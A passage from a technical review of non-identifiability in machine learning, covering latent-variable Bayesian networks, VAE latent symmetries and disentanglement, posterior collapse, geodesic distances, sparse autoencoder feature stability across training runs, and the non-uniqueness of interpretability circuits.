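| Goldberg | −1.03 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Williams | −1.03 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Yuan | −1.28 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| Depeweg | −2.34 | −1.97 | −1.97 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the starting point. NCAI also beat the mean-field method on all six real data sets. On the data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, an ordinary Bayesian network had a higher log-likelihood, but its 95% intervals covered only about 80% of the data, compared with 94% for NCAI.

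The proved bias affects the single most probable combination of weights and latent inputs. If we average over $z$ first in the simple example, $y$ has mean $Wx$, so the data determine $W$. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether exact averaging also gives the right predictions for nonlinear networks in general. In their experiments, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler they treat as the gold standard, separated noise from uncertainty about the function much as NCAI did, while the mean-field method did not.

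## Variational autoencoders: transforming the latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) resembles factor analysis with a neural network in place of the loading matrix. It assumes that each observation $x$, such as an image, comes from a few latent variables $z$:

$$z \sim N(0, I), \qquad x = f(z) + \varepsilon.$$

The decoder $f$ is a network that turns a latent point into an image, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A second network, the encoder, takes an image and returns an approximate posterior for $z$, usually a normal distribution with independent coordinates. Training adjusts both networks to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

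VAEs can generate new data, but researchers also study the latent points themselves, for example to trace how proteins evolved or to compare types of brain cell. Interpreting these points is risky because a flexible decoder can compensate for far more changes to the latent space than a loading matrix can.

### Rotating and twisting the latent space

As in factor analysis, we can rotate the latent space by a matrix $R$ without changing the distribution of images if we replace the decoder $f(z)$ with $f(R^\top z)$. An image that came from $z$ then comes from $Rz$. In a typical network, we only need to multiply the decoder's first-layer weights by $R^\top$. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that the latent variables of an ordinary VAE are not identifiable.

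Unlike a loading matrix, a neural decoder can also undo nonlinear changes to the latent variables $z$. If $h$ is an invertible map and $h(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, then the decoder $f(h^{-1}(z))$ produces the same distribution of images as $f(z)$.

One such map is a twist that turns each point around the origin by 45 degrees times its distance from the origin. The Gaussian density depends only on that distance, which stays the same, and the twist preserves areas because it turns every thin ring as a whole. The latent distribution is therefore unchanged, but the coordinates are mixed:

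| Original point | Angle of turn | New point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (2, 0) | 90° | (0, 2) |
| (3, 0) | 135° | (−2.12, 2.12) |

If the first coordinate represents a face's age and the second its smile, the three original points differ only in age. In the twisted model, they differ in both coordinates, and making a face older without changing its smile requires moving along a spiral.

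The twist also affects interpolation, where people average two latent points to generate an image between two others. The average of the first and third original points is the second, $(2, 0)$. The average of their new positions is $(-0.71, 1.41)$, which the new decoder turns into the image that the old decoder produced at $(1.11, 1.13)$. The two models therefore produce different faces halfway between the same two faces, even though they give every data set the same probability.

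A rotation of the plane has one free angle, but a twist can have a different angle at every radius, so describing all twists takes infinitely many numbers. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, also describe twists confined to a small ball around any chosen point, which can be combined into a very large family. The exact result is about functions, not the weights of a particular network, so a decoder of fixed size may only be able to compensate approximately for a complicated twist.

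### Why independent, non-Gaussian latents are not enough

Nonlinear independent component analysis is the problem of recovering independent components $s$ from $x = f(s)$, where $f$ is an unknown invertible function. Non-Gaussian components rule out the rotation in the linear version but not in the nonlinear one, because there we can convert each component to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls this the "rotated-Gaussian" map.

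If two independent components are uniform between 0 and 1, the point $(0.84, 0.50)$ corresponds to $(1, 0)$ on a Gaussian scale. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which converts to $(0.76, 0.76)$ back on the uniform scale. Applying this procedure to every point gives new components that are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

An older construction, which Georges Darmois published in 1952, shows how easy it is to construct independent components. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height, that percentile is independent of height, so height and the percentile count as two independent components. Weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight are also independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we can start from any transformed combination of the two measurements,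 so independence alone cannot show which components are the original ones.

### The case against unsupervised disentanglement

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to train VAEs without labels so that each latent coordinate would follow one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. They called this disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the symmetry to argue that disentanglement without labels is impossible in general. They proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A method that uses only images therefore cannot distinguish the original model from the mixed one.

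To test how much this matters in practice, they trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of VAE, seven image data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys with known factors, so the researchers could score each model with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Measures that need no labels, such as how well the model reconstructed images, were not a reliable way to identify the good runs.

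Tuning on another data set where the factors are known didn't help much either. Settings chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when both data sets used the same disentanglement measure, and in 54.9% when the measures differed. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that higher disentanglement scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although they warn that few of their models were well disentangled.

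The theorem covers arbitrary decoders and data, so it doesn't rule out methods whose built-in biases suit the data. Ordinary VAEs have such a bias. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the likelihood, but it can change the lower bound used in training, because the encoder's approximate posterior has independent coordinates. The bound is tighter when the true posterior does too.

In the four-test example from the factor-analysis section, the two coordinates of a pupil's posterior are independent when the axes are general ability and the verbal–mathematical contrast. They are correlated when the axes are separate verbal and mathematical abilities, and the best encoder with independent coordinates then gives a bound that is lower by 0.087 per pupil, or 87 for 1,000 pupils. Training would therefore favour the first pair of axes, although both fit the data equally well.

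Such a preference may explain why some VAEs find recognisable factors. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 finding that the standard disentanglement methods work only with this kind of encoder, and suggest that the methods' successes may be artefacts of a poor approximation to the posterior.

### Assumptions that restore the coordinates

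One way to recover the components is to observe another variable that affects their distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that the components depend on an observed auxiliary variable $u$, such as a class label or a time segment, and are independent of one another given $u$. Khemakhem and colleagues built this assumption into a VAE.

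Suppose that the two latent variables have variances 1 and 1 in one group, and 4 and 1 in another. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances in the second group are 2.5 and the correlation is 0.6. The coordinates are no longer independent within that group, so the model rules out the rotation. If the groups differ only in their means, each group's distribution is still a round Gaussian after the rotation, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the model can't rule out the rotation in this case.

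Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for unrestricted nonlinear mixing. Suppose that in group $u$, component $i$ has log density $b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{u,i}\, q_i(s_i)$ up to a constant, and let $g$ be the inverse of $f$. The log density of the data also contains a term for how much $f$ stretches space at each point. This term is the same in every group, so it cancels when we subtract group 0:

$$\log p_u(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{u,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(g_i(x)) + \text{constant}.$$

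The data determine the left-hand side. With enough groups that differ in enough ways, these equations determine the functions $q_i(g_i(x))$ up to a linear transformation and constants. Linear independent component analysis can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity, if the components are also independent across all groups combined. If $q_i(s) = s^2$, for example, we recover only the square of a component, not its sign.

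The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires at least $nk + 1$ distinct values of $u$ for $n$ latent variables with $k$ varying parameters each. For example, five Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both vary require 11 values. The decoder must also be injective, meaning that different latent points never give the same output. In simulations with five latent variables and 40 segments, the estimated components had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed. The simulated data met the theorem's assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about real data, where nobody knows whether the components are independent given $u$. In a corrigendum, Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error.

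Time series can supply the extra information without labels. If the components are independent series, each must be independent of the others' past, present and future values. Darmois's percentile is independent of height at the same moment, but it usually depends on height at earlier moments. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, this requirement identifies each component up to order and an increasing or decreasing transformation, if the series depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

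The other approach is to restrict the decoder. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if the decoder preserves angles, three or more independent components are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, as long as at most one is Gaussian. The twist does not preserve angles, since it turns a right angle at $(1, 0)$ into an angle of about 52 degrees. Rotations do, so the theorem still has to exclude cases with more than one Gaussian component.

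Preserving angles is a severe restriction when there are as many latent variables as measurements, but it allows many more decoders when there are fewer latent variables. For the broader class of decoders that keep only the coordinate axes perpendicular, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker, local result that gradually deforming the decoder inside the latent region, while keeping it fixed at the edges, always changes the data distribution. Requiring the decoder to preserve volume does not rule out the twist, which already preserves volume. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes sparse connections between the components and the measurements, which can also rule out rotations. An analyst needs a reason other than ease of training to believe that the process behind the data has the assumed property.

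### Posterior collapse is a different problem

Some trained VAEs ignore their latent variables altogether. The posterior of $z$ is then the same as the prior for every image, which researchers call posterior collapse. Many blamed it on variational inference or on flexible neural networks. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, trace it to the model and the data. By Bayes' theorem,

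$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, p(x \mid z),$$

so the posterior equals the prior exactly when $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every $z$. Wang and colleagues call $z$ non-identifiable in that case.

Collapse differs from a parameter symmetry because it happens within a single decoder, when all latent points explain the data equally well. A symmetry connects two different decoders, and under both of them we can still learn a lot about a latent point from its image. An invertible map such as the twist preserves the amount of information that $x$ carries about $z$, so it can neither cause collapse nor remove it.

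In one example, a hidden label selects one of two normal distributions for a latent point, and a flexible decoder turns that point into an observation. The data contain two clear clusters. With one set of best-fitting parameters, each label produces one cluster, while with another, the two normal distributions are identical and the decoder creates both clusters. Both sets give the same likelihood, but with the second, each label has probability 1/2 for every observation. Realigning the labels, the usual fix for label switching, doesn't help because the label has no effect in the second case.

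Their remedy is an injective decoder, which they build from gradients of convex functions. They report the share of latent coordinates that vary noticeably between data points, called active units, and the log-likelihood on test data:

| Data set | Active units, ordinary VAE | Active units, injective | Log-likelihood, ordinary VAE | Log-likelihood, injective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 1.0 | −258.8 | −242.3 |
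| Omniglot (characters) | 0.02 | 1.0 | −862.1 | −820.3 |
| Yahoo (text) | 0.0 | 0.8 | −519.7 | −519.5 |
| Yelp (text) | 0.0 | 0.7 | −635.9 | −634.2 |

The method clearly helps, but it does not guarantee an injective map. The gradient of a convex function is injective only if the function is strictly convex, and the paper does not require this. For instance, if all the network's weights are zero, the gradient is zero everywhere.

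Even a truly injective decoder rules out only exact collapse. If $x = 0.1z + \varepsilon$ and the noise has variance 1, different values of $z$ always give different distributions of $x$, but one observation reduces the variance of $z$ only from 1 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues show the same effect in a linear model fitted by MCMC, where the posterior approaches the prior as the noise increases. They also acknowledge that a poor variational approximation can collapse even when the exact posterior doesn't. Their decoder also takes much more computation to train, as they acknowledge.

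### Measuring distances through the decoder

Syrota and colleagues don't try to recover the coordinates. They argue that many scientists want to know how far apart two cells or proteins are and don't care about the axes. Ordinary latent distances can't be used for this. When the team retrained a VAE on gene-activity data from brain cells, the clusters looked similar each time, but the distances between them changed considerably. In the twist example, the two gaps between the three points were each 1 unit before the twist, and 1.47 and 2.12 units after it.

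Their solution is to measure a path between two latent points by the length of its decoded version. Let $J(z)$ be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at $z$. The length of a latent path $\gamma(t)$ is

$$\int \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top\, G(\gamma(t))\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt, \qquad G(z) = J(z)^\top J(z).$$

Geometers call $G$ the pullback metric because it carries lengths from the data space back to the latent space. The distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, and this path is called a geodesic.

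To show that this distance is identifiable, suppose that two decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ are both injective and produce the same set of outputs. The map $A(z) = f_b^{-1}(f_a(z))$ takes each latent point of the first model to the point in the second with the same output. It therefore takes each path to one that decodes to the same curve and has the same length, so distances agree in the two models. Angles and volumes measured with $G$ are identifiable for the same reason.

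If the original decoder in the twist example outputs $(z_1, z_2)$, then in both models each gap has length 1 and the midpoint of the geodesic between the outer points decodes to $(2, 0)$.

The theorem requires smooth decoders, a bounded latent region, and derivatives that never vanish in any latent direction. The most demanding conditions are that the decoders are injective, which ordinary VAEs do not guarantee, and that they have exactly the same set of outputs, which will be only approximately true of two networks trained on finite data. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the decoded surface is flat, meaning that one could unroll it onto a plane without stretching it.

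To test the theory, they trained 30 models from different random seeds on each of two data sets and measured the distance between the two images in each of the same 100 pairs of test images. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. The first data set contained three kinds of handwritten digit, and the models trained on it had two latent variables and injective decoders. The second contained photographs of celebrities, and its models had 64 latent variables and ordinary decoders that might not be injective.

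Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones for both the digits ($t = -8.64$) and the faces ($t = -22.33$). The paper reports $p$-values of 1.00 because its null hypothesis was the claim the test was meant to support, that geodesic distances vary less. With the opposite null hypothesis, the same statistics give $p$-values close to zero.

A stable distance isn't necessarily useful, however. For example, the pixel-by-pixel distance between two test images doesn't vary between models because it is calculated without one. The faces generated along geodesics and along straight lines also looked very similar. The stronger argument for geodesic distances is that they follow the surface of plausible images that the model has learned, but the experiment didn't test whether using them leads to better scientific conclusions.

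The distances also depend on how one measures length in the data space. If the data are heights and weights, measuring height in centimetres instead of metres gives it far more influence. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. The choice is harder for images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) argues that pixel distances match human perception poorly and are highly sensitive to changes that people can't see. A different measure of image similarity gives different geodesics, and the identifiability theorem provides no way to choose between them.

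Shortest paths can also cut through regions with little data, where the decoder's output is unreliable. Syrota and colleagues train eight decoders for each model and measure a path's length by comparing the outputs of randomly chosen pairs of decoders at neighbouring points. Paths are longer where the decoders disagree, so the shortest ones tend to avoid those regions. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines paths that favour regions of high probability, and its method can be applied to many kinds of generative model.

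Every geodesic requires its own optimisation, which makes the method slow. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) describes newer methods that use invertible networks to do the calculations in a simpler space. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) tests a version of the pullback metric that reduces computation by not recomputing the decoder's derivatives at every point. It also tests metrics built from the positions of the encoded data in the latent space. The theorem of Syrota and colleagues doesn't cover this second kind, because a twist moves the encoded points and can change the distances computed from them.

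Causal analysis often needs to split the latent space into separate factors and test whether they are independent. This requires a choice of coordinates, which Syrota and colleagues accept that their method can't supply.

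## Sparse autoencoders: different feature dictionaries from the same language model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that approximates each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that the entries, usually called features or latents, correspond to concepts that the model uses. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

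$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b'.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries, and the code $z$ gives the strength of each one. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. A standard SAE keeps $z$ sparse with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of its values (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A typical small SAE has 4,096 entries for activations of 768 numbers, with 40 entries active at a time.

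### Exact symmetries and rival dictionaries

An SAE has the symmetries of any network with one hidden layer, so we can reorder its entries and, with a ReLU, scale up an entry's encoder while scaling down its column of $D$ by the same factor. Shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns to match would keep lowering the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the standard training recipe prevents this by giving every column length 1. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, do this by rescaling the columns after every training step. In a TopK SAE without this constraint, only a common rescaling of all the entries is an exact symmetry, because rescaling one entry can change whether it is among the $k$ largest.

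That leaves the order, which researchers can handle by matching the entries of two SAEs. The harder problem is that two dictionaries can fit about equally well when no symmetry connects them. Take a plane with these four unit vectors:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.8, 0.6), \quad d_4 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The activation $(1.4, 1.4)$ equals both $1.4\,d_1 + 1.4\,d_2$ and $d_3 + d_4$, so either pair describes it with two entries. If the model sometimes produces $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, each of these needs only one entry from $d_1$ and $d_2$, but it needs both $d_3$ and $d_4$, one with a negative coefficient. Sparsity can therefore identify the axes, but only if the data contain enough cases where the features occur separately.

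### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of two SAEs by solving an assignment problem, as in relabelling clusters. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

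Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared about 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Using larger dictionaries or letting more latents be active at once reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

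Shared latents had clearer explanations on average, but some unshared ones were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

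Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism goes too far and that researchers should routinely measure consistency. Their measure is the average absolute cosine between matched dictionary entries:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching of the $d$ entries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. The similarity depended strongly on how often a feature was active:

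| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average similarity of 0.80 and the shared fraction of 42% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, compared only decoder vectors, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. But the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how similar in meaning the explanations of the two features in each pair were, giving pairs in that group 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar pairs 1.7.

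The two papers report conflicting results about which SAE architecture is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent on Pythia-160M and that standard SAEs were less consistent. The ranking may depend on the language model and on how carefully each architecture was tuned.

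Two runs can have low consistency with each other even when both have found the true features. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The best-matching entries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other because their surplus entries differed. With 80 entries for 800 true features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs.

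### Unstable features in a stable subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%, and more often responded to word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

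Individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. This resembles factor analysis, where the data determine the space of the factors but not the axes. The comparison is limited because the subspaces had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and agreement between such large subspaces is weaker evidence of common structure than agreement between low-dimensional ones.

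Stability also depends on $k$, the number of entries that may be active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. Six statistics from a single run ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, so researchers may not need to train many SAEs to find the features that are likely to be unstable.

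A shared random seed can make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Using one seed, like setting $b = 0$ in the thermometer model, makes results comparable without showing that the data support them. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may have helped another team match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the reported stability of "archetypal" SAEs to shared initial weights. The paper's own method, which aligns each entry's encoder and decoder vectors, made separately seeded dictionaries more similar on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

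### When sparse codes are unique

Mathematicians studied the same problem before SAEs existed, under the name dictionary learning. One of their conditions uses the spark of a dictionary $D$, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different exact codes with at most $k$ active entries. To see why, suppose that $Dz = Dz'$, where $z$ and $z'$ each have at most $k$ active entries. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Any $2k$ columns of $D$ are linearly independent, so $z = z'$.

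In the example with four vectors, any two are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active entry are therefore unique, but codes with two are not. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, well above the 80 it must exceed to guarantee unique codes for $k = 40$, but computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general.

These results assume a known dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for the case where it is unknown. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of

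$$k \binom{d}{k}^{2}$$

examples with $k$-sparse codes, they must be the same up to order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages all the required properties. In their smallest experiment, with $d = 16$ and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 examples. TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features with only 50,000, so the number is sufficient but not necessary. With 4,096 entries and $k = 40$, it exceeds $10^{194}$. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem helps explain why sparsity can identify a dictionary but doesn't guarantee it for a language model.

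The spark condition also ignores noise. Two columns that are almost parallel are independent, but a small error can shift most of the code from one to the other. The restricted isometry property deals with this by requiring

$$(1 - \delta)\|v\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dv\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\|v\|^2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, where $\delta < 1$. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct $x$ to within $\epsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so

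$$\|z - z'\| \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.19$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the codes can differ by at most 0.22. In the four-vector example, $v = (1.4, 1.4, -1, -1)$ gives $Dv = 0$, so no $\delta$ below 1 works.

Checking every combination of $2k$ columns is also infeasible. A faster test uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. The codes are guaranteed to be unique if $\mu(2k - 1) < 1$. But any 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so with $k = 40$ the value of $\mu(2k - 1)$ is at least 2.6. No dictionary of this size can pass the test, even if its codes are unique.

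Uniqueness is easier to prove when features are extremely rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, under some further conditions, an SAE has a unique best solution that recovers the true features as the chance of two features occurring together goes to zero. But language-model SAEs usually need dozens of active entries per token.

### Why a stable dictionary is not enough

Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still describe an activation with different entries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries for some inputs. For $k = 2$, their construction is essentially the four-vector example. The general proof places all the entries in a space of only $k$ dimensions, which is unrealistic for a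 language model, so the theorem shows only that the problem can occur.

To test whether codes are stable in practice, Nelson and colleagues matched the entries of separately trained SAEs and compared which ones were active for the same input. For TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, matched entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active entries agreed. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the dictionaries, so the comparison isn't a pure test of the theorem.

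They made three changes to the TopK SAE:

1. Codes may be negative, and the SAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size. One entry can then represent a direction and its opposite, where ordinary SAEs often learn two.
2. A penalty discourages overlap between entries that occur in the data. This is an approximate version of the isometry condition, which covers only the combined active entries of pairs of observed inputs instead of every possible combination.
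3. The encoder refines its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

For a set $S$ of entries with length 1, the penalty is the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$. This simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} \cos^2(d_i, d_j).$$

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct the data well. The data must also contain sufficiently varied combinations of features. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that one of the original assumptions about this variety was too weak and replaced it.

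The measured results on Pythia-160M are mixed. "Overlap" is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active entries | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative codes | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With negative codes and penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

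Allowing negative codes produced the largest gain, raising agreement to about 31 of 40 entries. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap, but on the image model DINOv2 it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The full model had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but was less stable than the TopK baseline. On artificial data with random features, however, it raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem on real data is optimisation.

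The theorem may not apply to these SAEs. Uniqueness fails if an eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$ is zero. With 80 entries in $S$, one zero eigenvalue adds only about 0.013 to the average that the penalty measures, so the reported averages of 0.11 to 0.18 on Pythia don't rule one out. More stable codes were also not clearly more useful. All four versions detected known concepts with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909, and plain TopK was the best at removing spurious correlations.

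### Putting the entries in order

Another approach removes the permutation symmetry during training. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from only the first $\ell$ dictionary entries, for many values of $\ell$. The most useful entries therefore tend to come first, much as principal component analysis orders axes by the variance they explain.

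They state a theorem that, under the spark condition, this training recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. The theorem can't hold as stated, because the order also depends on the features' strength. Suppose one feature occurs in 60% of inputs with strength 1 and a perpendicular one occurs in the other 40% with strength 10. With only the first entry available, the average squared error is 40 if that entry is the more common feature and 0.6 if it is the rarer one, so training puts the rarer feature first.

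The method helped on artificial data with 100 features, where the similarity between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66 and the similarity to the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the early entries were more stable than in the comparison models, which order their entries only in groups, but the later entries were less stable and the overall average was lower. Researchers match entries regardless of order when they compare dictionaries, so any gain in similarity must come from training that selects a different dictionary.

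### Many circuits in one small network

Some researchers look beyond features for circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation when the network and its weights are fixed. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

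In one of two searches, they started from the network, tried every possible subnetwork, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each unit that matched its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold each intermediate result. To test this causally, they replaced the activations of those units with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

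Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the number of truly different explanations, since adding an unneeded unit to a valid circuit can create another valid circuit. XOR also has only four noise-free input combinations, so a wrong explanation can pass by luck more easily than in a task with more combinations. Still, two different algorithms passed the causal test, regardless of how we count circuits.

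Some evidence comes from language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

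Separately trained networks can also need circuits of different sizes for the same behaviour. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to tell without error whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

Only some of this non-uniqueness resembles a parameter symmetry. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can change the coordinates of a circuit's internal variables if we adjust the functions that use them, just as a decoder can compensate for a change in its latent space. But a network can also contain two separate pathways that each produce the right answer, and these don't have to be related by a change of coordinates.

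### What a non-unique explanation is worth

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, a feature that lets researchers steer a model is valuable even if another training run wouldn't produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position, treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about the network. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends reporting uncertainty and repeating each analysis on a randomised network, because SAEs can find plausible features even in untrained language models.

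Song and colleagues reply that stability makes a useful decomposition more useful, because researchers can then reuse their interpretations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that success on test prompts carries over to new situations only if the evidence rules out rival explanations that would fail there. They cite SAE-based classifiers that failed when the data changed. The pragmatic view seems adequate for exploring a model or for an intervention that researchers can test directly. It gives much weaker support to a safety claim that a model has no feature for deception, because a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

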